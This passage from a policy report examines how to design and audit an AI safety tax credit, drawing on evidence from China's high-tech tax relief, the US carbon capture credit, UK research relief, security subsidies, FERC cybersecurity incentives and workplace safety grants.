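| Annual sales | Research threshold | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
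|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

### How much of the research firms had relabelled

The last column of the table contains the evidence of relabelling. Chinese accounting rules treat research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Inventing an expense is risky, because the tax authority can check it against invoices from the firm's suppliers. Relabelling a real administrative expense as research is much easier, and an auditor may not notice.

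The tax returns listed research separately from other administrative costs, and these other costs dropped sharply at the threshold. If firms had reached the threshold only by doing more research, their other administrative costs should have been much the same just above and just below it. For large firms, the drop equaled about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop where firms crossed a threshold that applied only to firms of other sizes, and no sign that firms had understated their sales to raise their research share.

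The drop alone isn't enough to calculate the relabelled share, because firms that chose to reach the threshold differed in other ways from firms that didn't. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research, the cost of certification and the risk of getting caught. They simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until its results matched the actual tax returns, including the spread of research spending, the productivity of firms on each side of the threshold and the drop in administrative costs. They used large firms for this step because those firms did more than 80 percent of the research.

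On average, firms that used the programme relabelled 24.2 percent of the research they reported. The share was about 4 percent for a firm near the low end and 42 percent for one near the high end. Firms with poor opportunities for real research relabelled the most.

But the programme also led the typical participating firm to do 16.4 percent more real research than it would have done otherwise. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9 percent. Average productivity among firms near the threshold rose by only about 0.8 percent, because the increase in research was much smaller than a doubling and many of these firms never took part.

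The relabelling estimate can mistake honest changes for relabelling, which matters for AI. A firm might cut its travel budget to pay for research, or start counting research that it had previously filed under general administration. Either would lower its other administrative costs. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other estimates barely changed, but they did not show what would happen if most of it was.

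### Would an ordinary credit have done better?

Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with a simplified American-style credit, which pays 20 percent on research above a baseline. By their measure, InnoCom cost about 2.5 yuan in tax for each yuan of extra real research. The American-style credit would cost 0.15 yuan if firms reported honestly. No real credit could cost that little, because the government would have to know exactly how much research each firm would have done anyway.

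Relabelling reverses the ranking, because the credit would cost 4.13 yuan per yuan of new research if firms relabelled 24 percent of their reported research under it too. That implies real research would rise by only about 1.2 percent. For example, a firm that would do 100 million yuan of research without the credit would do 101.2 million with it, but would report about 133 million if 24 percent of the reported total were relabelled. The credit is worth 15 percent of the increase after tax, so it would pay the firm about 5 million yuan for 1.2 million of new research. A small amount of relabelling can therefore greatly raise the cost of an incremental credit, since all the relabelled spending counts as an increase over the baseline. In the model, the credit becomes as cheap as InnoCom only when the relabelled share falls below about 14 percent.

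Chen and colleagues think relabelling would be easier under a credit than under InnoCom, which let the tax authority concentrate its audits on the firms that applied. Under a credit, it would have to spread them over every firm that does research. But in their simulations, a bigger InnoCom tax cut attracted firms with worse projects and more reason to cheat. At a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

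The case for using a threshold to choose whom to audit is weaker for frontier AI. A safety credit would have only a handful of large claimants, so the IRS could audit all of them every year.

### Carbon credits without an approved plan

The US carbon capture credit, in section 45Q of the tax code, ought to be easier to check. Companies receive a set sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide that they capture and store underground or put to an approved use, and they can meter the gas as it goes into a well. Congress created the credit in 2008 and substantially revised it in 2018, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRC 45Q Credit Under IRS Scrutiny* (2020).

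A company that stored the gas also needed a monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan set out how the company would watch for leaks at that site and calculate how much gas stayed underground, and the company had to report the results each year.

In 2019 Senator Menendez asked why companies had claimed credits for far more carbon than they had reported to the EPA. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2020), found that many of them had claimed credits without an approved plan. Between 2010 and 2019, 672 taxpayers claimed a little over $1 billion. Ten of them accounted for 99.9 percent of the money and claimed $893.9 million, or 87 percent of the total, in years when they had no approved plan.

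Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Five Fast Facts about Oversight of the 45Q Tax Credit* (2024) describes these claims as fraudulent, but TIGTA wrote only that the companies had failed to comply. Some of the carbon may well be securely underground, but without a monitoring plan the government had no good way to know, and the law did not allow the credit.

The IRS caught much of this itself. By early 2020 it had examined 17 of the 25 tax returns involved and rejected the whole credit on 14 of them, about $531 million in total. That left about $363 million in improper claims. Brad Crabtree, who directed an industry-backed group called the Carbon Capture Coalition, argued that the rejections showed companies the IRS was serious, according to the Washington Examiner's *Treasury watchdog finds hundreds of millions in improperly claimed carbon capture tax*. That is probably true of the companies the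 IRS audited, but the IRS had acted against only four of the ten companies.

The missing check would have been easy. The EPA posts every approved plan on its website, so an IRS employee could have compared ten names with the public list in an afternoon. But neither the IRS manual nor the instructions for the tax form told examiners to coordinate with the EPA, and the two agencies had no agreement to share information about claims. IRS managers told TIGTA that checking everyone would take a special campaign. Checking everyone was hardly necessary, since the other 662 claimants had received about $1,500 each on average.

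### What happens when the carbon leaks

In January 2021, the Treasury issued regulations that kept the EPA plan as the main way to prove secure storage. Companies that inject carbon dioxide to push more oil out of the ground may instead follow an international technical standard and have an independent engineer or geologist certify the result.

The regulations also include recapture, the repayment of credits when stored gas leaks. The company first subtracts the leak from the amount it stored that year. If the leak is larger, the company repays the credit on the difference, starting with the most recent year and going back no more than three years.

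Suppose a company earns a credit of $85 a tonne for storing 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 1.5 million tonnes escape in its fifth year. It receives no credit for that year, repays $42.5 million for the other 500,000 tonnes, and keeps the rest of its earlier credits. This rule is fairer than the recapture in the 2025 draft by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, because the repayment depends on how much carbon dioxide escapes rather than on how much the company once claimed.

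However, the risk of repayment ends no later than three years after the last year in which the company claims the credit. A company whose site leaks ten years after its last claim owes nothing, even though carbon dioxide has to stay underground for centuries to help the climate. The rule also excuses leaks unrelated to how the company chose or ran the site, such as those from a volcanic eruption. A longer period would protect the public better but would make investors warier of storage projects.

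Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that the rules still do too little to ensure that companies store the carbon they claim or that it stays stored. The system also depends on the EPA continuing to collect the reports. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting programme.

### Tighter checks in the UK

HMRC estimates that error and fraud took 6.4 percent of British research relief in 2023–24, or £493 million, down from 17.6 percent, or £1.3 billion, two years earlier. It attributes much of the fall to stricter rules, especially the requirement since August 2023 that companies submit a form describing their research with every claim. The improvement looks real, but its size is uncertain. The true rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8 to 11.1 percent, and HMRC has changed how it estimates errors by large companies. Ingham's *R&D tax credit claims fall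 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (2026) reports that the number of claims fell by a further 17 percent in 2024–25, to 40,325, even as total relief rose to £8.2 billion. Many of the lost claims were probably invalid, since HMRC's random checks for 2020–21 had found no qualifying research in a quarter of claims, as the accountancy body ICAEW reported. But CIOT's *R&D tax relief crackdown deterring genuine claims, Institute warns* (2023) describes HMRC rejecting legitimate claims and wearing other claimants down with bureaucracy. Tax Adviser's *R&D changes risk discouraging genuine innovation* reports that first-time applicants to the scheme for smaller firms fell from more than 13,000 to 7,230 in a single year. Some of those who stayed away must have had valid claims, though HMRC's figures don't show how many.

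### What the authorities could check

Each government relied on a different kind of evidence.

| Subsidy | What the firm reported | Easiest thing to check | What that check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's high-tech tax cut | Spending under an accounting heading | Whether the firm really paid the money | Whether it paid for research |
| US carbon capture credit | Tonnes of gas stored | Whether the EPA had approved a monitoring plan | Bad measurements and later leaks |
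| UK research relief | A description of its research | Whether the description is complete and plausible | Ordinary work that a skilled adviser describes as research |

The two error rates aren't comparable, because the American figure counts the whole credit as improper if the plan was missing, while the Chinese figure is an estimate of how much of each firm's reported spending was false. Still, the carbon capture credit had an enormous compliance problem even though its result was the most measurable, because for years nobody made the check a condition of getting the money.

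The British evidence suggests that many false claims are not deliberate. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of the 2020–21 claims, although around half contained some error. Companies may mistake difficult or unusual work for research. AI developers could make the same kind of mistake about safety, particularly when a project helps with both safety and capability. Heavier penalties for fraud would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

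### Checking an AI safety claim

A threshold would be a poor way to start. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, and Congress offers a 25 percent credit on all its safety spending if that spending reaches 6 percent of its research total. A developer that spends $580 million on safety would get nothing, but relabelling another $20 million of research as safety would earn it $150 million. Chen and colleagues found that firms could overstate their research slightly at little risk, and that the risk rose quickly with larger exaggerations. ARI's requirement to spend more than the previous year creates the same kind of jump in the credit. If Congress paid only on spending above the 6 percent level, relabelling that $20 million would earn the developer nothing.

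It would also be hard to repeat the Chinese test for relabelling. There are too few frontier developers to compare, and other costs would also fall if the credit worked, because people and chips would move from capability work to safety work. An auditor would have to find out whether the researchers' work had changed.

The most useful lesson from section 45Q is that a technical agency should approve a claim before the IRS pays it. Developers could be required to register a plan for each large project with a body such as NIST, much as drug companies seek orphan designation. The IRS could then refuse any claim without a certificate number, and its examiners would not have to remember to ask another agency, as they did with carbon capture claims.

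This would need a small expert staff. Twenty reviewers at a full cost of $400,000 each would cost the government $8 million a year, less than 3 percent of the roughly $300 million a year that a 25 percent credit might pay Anthropic alone. Delay could be a bigger problem than the expense, because a lab can't wait six months for permission to investigate a new kind of attack. Congress could let costs count from the day the developer registers the project and withhold only the payment until the review is finished.

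The agency would still be certifying only a plan, which the developer might carry out badly or not at all. A certificate would also miss some valuable safety work that begins as an accidental discovery. The UK is testing a less strict form of early review. Since May 2026, smaller firms have been able to ask HMRC for free, voluntary guidance on the difficult parts of a claim before submitting it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. This should reduce honest mistakes, but companies that intend to exaggerate have no reason to seek guidance.

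Small claimants need different treatment. An independent testing firm might give up on a $40,000 credit if applying costs it $15,000 in staff time and advice. But the ICAEW reports that small claims had the highest rate of non-compliance, so the government would still have to check them. In the UK, 6 percent of claims account for 69 percent of the relief, according to Ingham. An agency could review every large claim in full, give small firms a short form and investigate a random sample of their claims. The sample would miss most individual errors, but it would show how common they were. HMRC had estimated error and fraud for 2020–21 at 3.6 percent before it began random checks, which raised the estimate to 16.7 percent.

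Auditing payroll records and compute logs after the work is done would be fairly cheap, since developers already keep most of them. A technical reviewer would still have to decide whether the work concerned safety.

Proving that a model has become safer is even harder. Testing the same model before and after the safety work would take computing power, skilled staff and access to the developer's systems, and the developer might train the model to pass that particular test. The credit would be easier to administer if it paid for work that a reviewer could confirm was done, such as a completed set of attacks on a model.

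Recapture could follow the same principle. The government can't base a repayment on a safety failure as precisely as on a carbon leak, but it can base one on work the developer never did. If a developer claimed the credit for 500 hours of testing but ran only 200, it would repay the credit for the missing 300.

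## Tax breaks and rate incentives for chemical security and cybersecurity

A safety credit that included security would pay part of what developers spend to protect their model weights from theft. Governments have subsidised private security at farm suppliers, small businesses and electric utilities. The sums were small, but these programmes show how such subsidies work and why companies may not bother to claim them.

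### How much security a company will pay for

The accident formula in Tsoy's supply-chain model matches one from the 2002 model by Gordon and Loeb, who worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In the notation of *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to their model, v is the probability of a breach at the company's current level of security, and L is what a breach would cost the company. Its expected loss is therefore vL. If it spends another z dollars on security, the probability falls to S(z, v), and the company gains

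(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The company makes the most effective fixes first, so each further dollar prevents less loss than the one before. It stops when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. By then it has spent only a fraction of vL and still faces some risk.

The size of that fraction depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same small proportion of the remaining risk, and let x be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. As long as x is more than $1, the best amount to spend, as a share of vL, is

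ln(x) ÷ x

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when the first dollar prevents $2.72 of loss. If the first dollar prevents $20 of loss, the company should spend only 15 percent, because a little security removes most of the risk. If the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the company should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, found that the 37 percent ceiling holds for both main families of breach function they studied, but that other functions can justify spending half of the expected loss or more. They also found that a company should not always concentrate on its most vulnerable information, which may cost too much to protect.

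That second finding could apply to model weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence service could almost certainly steal a model, and the first dollar of extra defence would prevent only 50 cents of the developer's expected loss. The developer would then spend more on defence only if the credit exceeded 50 percent, so a 25 percent credit would have no effect.

The original model counts only the company's own losses. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added outsiders' losses in an article included in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They found that counting these losses raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37 percent of outsiders' expected losses.

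For a worked example, suppose that spending z million dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + z. Without further spending, the company expects to lose $9 million a year and outsiders expect to lose $16 million. If a credit pays a share s of the cost, the company spends until

1 + z = √(9 ÷ (1 − s))

The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The total leaves out the credit itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to the company.

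| Credit rate | Company spends on security | Company's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total of the three | Cost of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 10.33 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.46 | 2.60 | 4.62 | 9.68 | 0.62 |
| 64% | 4.00 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 9.00 | 2.56 |

The 25 percent credit costs the government more than the $460,000 of new security it produces. It is still worthwhile in this example because it reduces outsiders' expected loss by about $710,000 and also reduces the company's.

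The total is lowest when the credit rate equals the outsiders' share of the whole expected loss, which here is 16 ÷ 25, or 64 percent. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the best rate would be 90 percent. But a developer that pays only 10 percent of the bill has little reason to look for a good price.

All of this assumes that the company knows its own risk. A company that wrongly believes nobody will attack it expects no losses, so it will not buy security unless the credit covers the full price.

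### The credit for securing farm chemicals

Criminals can turn fertiliser into explosives, so a farm supplier's poor locks can endanger people who never did business with it. In 2008 Congress added section 45O to the tax code, creating a tax credit for protecting such chemicals. The credit was 30 percent of qualifying spending, up to $100,000 for each facility, according to U.S. Congress' *Agricultural Chemicals Security Credit*. It therefore applied to the first $333,333 that a business spent at a site, as The Tax Adviser notes.

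Each site's limit was $100,000, minus any credits claimed for it in the previous five tax years. Since the credit ran only from May 2008 to the end of 2012, a site could in effect receive no more than $100,000 in total. A business could claim up to $2 million a year across all its sites, enough for 20 sites at the maximum.

Businesses at every stage from manufacture to distribution could qualify for the credit. It was not refundable, but a business could carry any unused part to other years under the same rules as the research credit, according to Anchin (2011).

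The eligible measures included:

- locks on tank valves, and additives that make a chemical useless to criminals
- fences and other protection around the site
- security lighting, cameras and intrusion sensors
- computer and network security
- vulnerability assessments and site security plans

An IRS examiner could check most of these against an invoice, but an invoice for a fence doesn't show whether the business would have built it anyway. A site that already planned to spend $400,000 could collect the full $100,000, so the credit gave it no reason to spend more. The credit did encourage more spending at a site that planned to spend $50,000, because it would also pay 30 percent of the next camera.

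The tax form asked businesses to report each type of spending separately, so the IRS could see what they had bought. To find out whether the credit worked, an evaluator would also need each site's security spending before May 2008 and its record of thefts. Sites that stored dangerous chemicals outside the scope of the credit would make a useful comparison group.

### Maryland's credit for small businesses

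Since 2018 Maryland has given small businesses a tax credit for half the cost of cybersecurity products or services bought from an approved local company. The buyer must have fewer than 50 employees in the state and can receive up to $50,000. Purchases from any one seller can earn no more than $200,000 in credits a year. The state could award up to $2 million in credits in the first year and up to $4 million in each later year.

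Businesses have used very little of this money. *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues, 2023) found that 86 businesses had received a total of $2.1 million by June 2023, out of more than 100,000 businesses that met the size limit. From 2018 to 2022, the state awarded about 11 percent of what the law allowed.

Hill and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some owners may not have heard of the credit, and others may have found security too expensive even at half price. The credit is not refundable, so a business that owed no state income tax got nothing from it. Many owners also saw no danger; in one survey, only 37 percent of small-business owners thought they were at risk of a cyberattack. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the other 63 percent would have little reason to buy security at any price.

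Buyers also had few sellers to choose from, with only 25 companies on the list in July 2023. Maryland wanted the credit to support its own cybersecurity industry, so sellers had to be headquartered there. Nearly all of them qualified by having less than $5 million in annual revenue. One seller, Epoch, advertised the credit on its website and accounted for almost half of all the credits. In 2019 the state approved $251,048 of credits for Epoch's customers and later had to take back the $51,048 that exceeded the limit.

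This suggests that a credit can depend heavily on sellers to promote it. Large AI developers employ tax specialists, so an AI safety credit would not need sellers to promote it to them. Small companies that adapt other developers' models might, like Maryland's small businesses, be unaware of both the risk and the credit.

The evaluators thought that some of the money had probably gone to businesses that would have bought the security anyway. The state's commerce department said that when a seller reached its $200,000 limit, its customers usually went ahead without the credit. Many had already signed contracts, though, so this is weak evidence about businesses that were still deciding. The department's account would also not include businesses that gave up before signing.

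Maryland could have run a better test by comparing the later security spending and breaches of buyers who got the credit with those of buyers who missed out because their seller had reached its limit. It would have needed to keep records of unsuccessful applicants and survey both groups. The commerce department instead counted any help to any Maryland business as a success.

Hill and colleagues recommended that lawmakers consider ending the credit and look at alternatives such as grants. If lawmakers kept it, the evaluators wanted it to favour new spending and perhaps to pay more in industries at higher risk. Crediting only spending above a baseline might not change much for small businesses. Over half of the buyers claimed the credit in only one year, perhaps often for a one-time installation, and a business buying security for the first time has a baseline of zero.

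Maryland was already planning to use federal money for an alternative to a tax credit. Contractors would scan the systems of 40 small businesses, train their staff and install the most urgently needed hardware and software, at up to $10,000 per business. This would help owners who don't know what to buy, which a tax credit can't do.

The commerce department preferred to expand the credit. A 2026 bill would have made it refundable, opened it to larger buyers and raised the limit for each seller to $1 million. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Income Tax* (2026) estimated that the state would lose about $3.6 million more in revenue a year. It assumed, rather than forecast, that the changes would raise awards from about $400,000 to the full $4 million. LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate but died in a House committee. The existing credit remains open,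 according to Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit*.

### Letting utilities earn a return on security

Electric utilities charge rates that regulators approve. A utility normally recovers an expense, such as a software subscription, in the year it pays the bill, without profit. When it builds a power line, it recovers the cost over many years and earns a return on the part customers have not yet repaid.

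In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to use these rates to encourage better cybersecurity. FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), also known as Order 893, lets a utility earn a return on some security expenses, as it does on a power line. The utility can spread the expenses over up to five years and earn the return on the part customers have not yet paid. For most security measures, this applies to expenses from the first five years after approval. There is no dollar limit, but FERC must find the resulting rates reasonable.

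The spending must materially improve security, and it must be voluntary and new. With a few exceptions, FERC excludes any activity that the utility began more than three months before it applied. This cutoff replaces a baseline, so the utility doesn't have to calculate its past spending.

The incentive is much smaller than the return a utility collects, because the utility has to finance the spending until it recovers the money. Suppose a utility spends $1 million on monitoring its network, recovers it in five equal annual payments and earns 10 percent a year on the unrecovered balance. It collects an extra $300,000 over the five years. If financing costs 8 percent a year, the utility pays $240,000 of that in financing and gains only $60,000, and if financing costs 10 percent, it gains nothing.

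The gain can be even smaller because company-wide security protects more than the transmission network. If a tenth of the $1 million were allocated to transmission, the utility would gain only $6,000 through its transmission rates. FERC estimated that an application would cost about $7,280 in staff time and each yearly report another $3,640.

FERC had also proposed to add two percentage points to the return that utilities' shareholders earn on security investments. Consumer advocates and several state regulators objected to the cost, and Michigan's regulator argued that the financial risk of an attack was already a much stronger incentive. FERC dropped the idea. American Electric Power, a large utility company, had wanted a smaller addition across its whole transmission network. An extra half a percentage point on $2 billion of shareholders' money, for example, would be $10 million a year,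 but the payment would have depended very little on how much a utility spent on security.

About 1,669 utilities were eligible, and FERC based its paperwork estimate on 50 applications a year. By 27 September 2024, almost 15 months after the rule took effect, nobody had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thinks the reward was too small for the trouble, especially since opponents could challenge an application and start an expensive legal dispute. It also points out that FERC excluded companies that sell power at market prices unless they switched to regulated rates. FERC commissioner James Danly had dissented from the rule because he thought it did not follow Congress's instructions, the American Public Power Association reported.

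The lack of applications is good evidence that the incentive was weak, but it doesn't mean utilities were neglecting security. They could already recover prudent security costs through their ordinary rates, and many had joined the main government-backed programme for sharing threat information.

A utility that receives the incentive must report its security spending to FERC each year, but these reports don't cover utilities that never apply. An evaluator would need spending records from before and after the rule for both groups. Gas pipelines could be another comparison group, because pipeline owners asked for the same incentive and FERC declined to include them.

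FERC also considered paying for results, such as fewer or less severe incidents, but no commenter explicitly supported this. Iowa's regulator pointed out that security failures are often hard to trace to one company or process. A year without a breach may also be luck, and so might a year in which nobody steals an AI developer's weights.

### Why lists of approved measures age quickly

FERC published a list of security measures that it would presume to be worthwhile. A utility that bought something on the list would not have to prove that the purchase improved security, although an opponent could still argue that it didn't in that utility's case. The utility would have to prove that any other purchase improved security.

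FERC's list had only two entries: joining the threat-sharing programme and monitoring activity inside the utility's own network. FERC wanted to be confident that each entry would help almost every utility, and it rejected many other suggestions as too vague or unproven. It left out penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, partly because the proposal didn't specify how utilities would fix the weaknesses the experts found.

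Regulators in Maryland and Pennsylvania warned that an out-of-date list would lead utilities to spend too much on old measures and too little on new ones. One of the two entries was already becoming obsolete, because in January 2023, three months before it issued the rule, FERC had ordered a mandatory standard for monitoring inside the networks of the more important grid systems. FERC (2026) lists that standard, CIP-015-1, among the mandatory reliability standards in a recent paperwork renewal. FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives* explains that a utility can claim the incentive for meeting a standard early, but that the incentive ends automatically once the spending becomes mandatory.

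This cut-off prevents customers from paying extra for work that the law already requires, but it also gives utilities a reason to delay the law. The Maryland and Pennsylvania regulators raised this objection, and FERC conceded that the people who draft standards might stretch out the deadlines. An AI developer that received $5 million a year for voluntary testing would have a similar reason to oppose a testing mandate. The two regulators suggested reducing the incentive over time, which would reward early adopters and give utilities less to gain from delay. Congress could do this for AI by lowering the credit rate each year on a fixed schedule.

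A list could work reasonably well for basic protection of model weights. It might include hardware that keeps weights encrypted, systems that record who has used them, and outside security assessments. These are easy to check, and thieves would learn little from a general list about how any one company protects itself. FERC gave a similar answer to critics who feared its list would help attackers.

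But good security also depends on restrictions that a developer doesn't buy, such as letting fewer employees access its weights and limiting how much data can leave its computers. These restrictions may cost little money, but they slow down research, and a credit for purchases would not compensate the developer for the lost time. The developer might buy every product on the list and still give hundreds of employees access to the weights.

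Approved tests of AI models would probably become outdated faster than security products, because developers can train their models to resist an attack once it is well known. A developer could then claim a credit every year for running attacks that no longer work on any of its models, while tests using new kinds of attack awaited approval.

FERC left out penetration tests because finding a weakness does not fix it, and the same reasoning applies to testing AI models. Congress could require developers to record what each test found and how they responded before they receive the credit. A developer that delays a model's release after finding a serious weakness should still qualify, or the credit would favour tests that find only problems that are easy to fix.

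Under FERC's case-by-case route, a utility can support its application by citing a recent alert in which a federal agency, such as the National Security Agency, recommends a specific technical defence. An AI credit could keep its list current in a similar way, by automatically covering any defence or test that NIST or a security agency had recommended in the past two years, without a new regulation each time. Developers would still need an individual review for defences that no agency had yet recommended, and that review would have to be much cheaper than the process that utilities avoided.

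## Grants and credits for workplace safety equipment

Several governments pay employers to buy safer equipment. Researchers can check whether these payments reduce injuries because insurers keep records of injured workers' claims. Security subsidies are harder to study, and governments learned little about whether theirs prevented attacks.

### Ohio's matching grants

The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, a state-run insurer, covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. It pays for medical care and lost wages when they get hurt at work, so it saves money when employers have fewer accidents. Since 1999, its Safety Intervention Grants have helped employers buy equipment such as lift tables, machine guards and slip-resistant flooring.

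In the first decade, the bureau paid $2 to $4 for every dollar an employer spent, up to $40,000 per grant. When the bureau paid $3 for every $1 from the employer, the employer paid 25 percent of the total cost, the same share as with a 75 percent tax credit. A bureau consultant assessed the workplace and its past claims before the grant, and the bureau later verified that the employer had installed the equipment.

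*The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) studied the 468 employers that received grants from 2003 to 2009. Each employer reported hours and insurance claims for the workers the equipment would affect, typically about 18 people, covering the two years before and the two years after it was introduced. Claims were already falling by 11 percent a year, so the study estimated how much further they fell with the equipment in place.

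| Outcome for the affected workers | Estimated fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per hour worked | 66% | 42% to 81% |
| Claims that involved lost working time | 78% | 61% to 88% |
| Claim costs per full-time worker | 81% | 73% to 88% |
| Cost of a typical claim | 30% | 13% to 44% |

The bureau quadrupled the programme's budget in 2014, partly because of these results, according to *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2023). By early 2023, the bureau had given another $75 million to more than 2,500 employers, and Missouri and Texas had set up similar programmes.

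### How much of the fall was luck

The study had no control group to account for regression to the mean. Employers are most likely to look for help after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whatever they do. Ohio's rules made this more likely, because for most of the period employers qualified only if they had at least one recent claim that the equipment could have prevented.

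If employers each average one preventable claim every two years, some will have none in a given two-year period and others will have two or three. Those with at least one claim will average about 1.6. If a grant program accepts only those employers, their claims will fall by 37 percent over the next two years even if the equipment does nothing.

But the rule can't explain the whole result. If accidents happen at random, the rule inflates the earlier count by at most one claim per employer, and the employers in the study had averaged 4.2 claims. The distortion would be greatest at small employers with few claims. The estimated fall was larger at employers with fewer than 100 staff (80 percent) than at bigger ones (53 percent), although small employers may also have had more to gain.

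Wurzelbacher and colleagues looked for other signs that luck explained the fall in claims. Affected workers' claims had risen by only 3 percent in the year before the grant, so a sudden bad year had probably not prompted most applications. Claims also kept falling throughout the two years after the grant, whereas a return to normal should have happened at once. But both years before the grant could have been unusually bad, and claim costs across the employers' whole workforces had jumped shortly before they applied. The team concluded that luck may have contributed but was probably not the main cause.

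No study with a comparison group appears to have tested the grants. The closest evidence concerns the same insurer's free safety visits. In *The Impact of a State-Based Workers' Compensation Insurer's Risk Control Services*, Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues matched more than 4,000 visited employers with similar ones that had no visit. They excluded the six months before the first visit because claims had spiked then, which would have made a before-and-after comparison misleading. Compared with the matched group, visited employers had slightly more claims, about the same number of lost-time claims and 14 percent lower costs per worker.

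I would not plan a budget around the 81 percent figure, because 14 percent is so much lower. But 14 percent is not an estimate of what the grants achieved, since advice may well do less than new machinery.

Whether the grants pay for themselves depends on how much they actually reduce the cost of claims. The bureau gave about $20,600 per employer, and claims had cost roughly $235 a year for each affected worker. At an employer with 18 such workers, an 81 percent fall would save about $3,400 a year and repay the grant in six years. A 20 percent fall would take 24 years. These figures count only the early payments on each claim. Eventual costs are about three times as high, and counting them would shorten the repayment periods to two years and eight years. Workers would also avoid pain and lost income that insurance doesn't cover.

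The study estimates what happened after employers installed the equipment, but anyone designing a subsidy also needs to know how many of them would have bought it without a grant. If the equipment cut claims by 66 percent and half the employers would have bought it anyway, the grants reduced claims by only 33 percent.

### Italy's race for grants

Italy's national accident insurer, INAIL, has put about €3 billion into safety grants since 2010. Castaldo, Ragazzi and Sella (2023), in *È possibile incentivare la sicurezza sui luoghi di lavoro?*, call it the longest-running and best-funded programme of its kind in the world. INAIL pays up to 65 percent of a project's cost, to a maximum of €130,000, and does not fund anything the law already requires. It checks the plan before approving the grant and the finished project before paying the balance. About 91 percent of applicants have fewer than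 50 workers.

Firms respond to the grant rate. When INAIL raised the share of costs it covered from 50 to 65 percent and the maximum grant from €100,000 to €130,000, the number of participating firms rose from 17,764 to 32,073 in a year. But these were firms that wanted a grant, and some would have made the investment anyway.

INAIL chooses among eligible firms on a "click day", when it accepts online applications in order of arrival until the money runs out, sometimes within seconds. About one in five firms succeeds. Firms that clicked a moment too late should be much like those that got through, so selection is almost like a lottery.

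Firms that miss out on a grant by bad luck can still pay for the project themselves. Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella, in *Risk management systems for occupational safety and health*, warn that this could make the projects look less effective than they are. But it helps in judging a subsidy, because comparing these firms with those that won grants shows what the grant added to what firms would have done without it.

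After click day, which firms get the money is no longer random. Between 29 and 51 percent of the selected firms, depending on the year, gave up or failed INAIL's checks and never received it. If well-run firms are more likely to finish, comparing the firms that finished with those that lost the lottery will overstate the grants' effect. Dettmann and colleagues described earlier estimates for one type of project as "very volatile and not reliable".

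That type is the risk management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The grant pays for consultants and certification instead of machinery. A newer analysis of 7,801 workplaces, *Evaluating incentives for investments to enhance occupational safety and health* (Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella, 2025), used success on click day to separate the grant's effect from other differences between firms. Its estimates imply that funding cut the rate of severe accidents per employee by about 27 percent and the rate of other accidents by 59 percent, but it found no measurable effect on the number of accidents of either type.

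Such a mismatch could arise if funded firms hired more staff, but the analysis doesn't establish this. The estimates also weakened when the team accounted for firms' finances. Some firms may have wanted the certificate mainly to bid for public contracts, a possibility the team had not yet tested.

Castaldo and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that the Italian grants reduce accidents, though they stress how hard this is to prove. Their conclusion seems fair, but the evidence on management systems is too unsettled for a reliable estimate.

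### Korea's credit for required equipment

South Korea offers a tax credit for investment in equipment that prevents industrial accidents, and in 2026 the government widened the list of eligible equipment to include smart monitoring systems, drones and robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Strategic Technology Commercialization Facilities to Increase from 61 to 64*. The credit also covers equipment that the law requires.

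Samil PwC's *Korean Tax Update* (2026) lists general rates of 1 percent for large companies, 5 percent for mid-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones. Companies can also claim 10 percent on investment above their average for the previous three years. For a large company that isn't increasing its investment, a 100 million won alarm system costs 99 million after the credit. A credit that small seems unlikely to change many decisions, especially when the same company could claim 30 to 40 percent for AI research.

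A credit for required equipment, like one for mandatory AI tests, improves safety only at firms that would not otherwise have complied. Italy's rule avoids paying firms to comply with the law, but INAIL then has to work out what the law already requires of each applicant. No published study appears to have measured whether the Korean credit raised safety spending or reduced accidents.

### What inspections achieve without a subsidy

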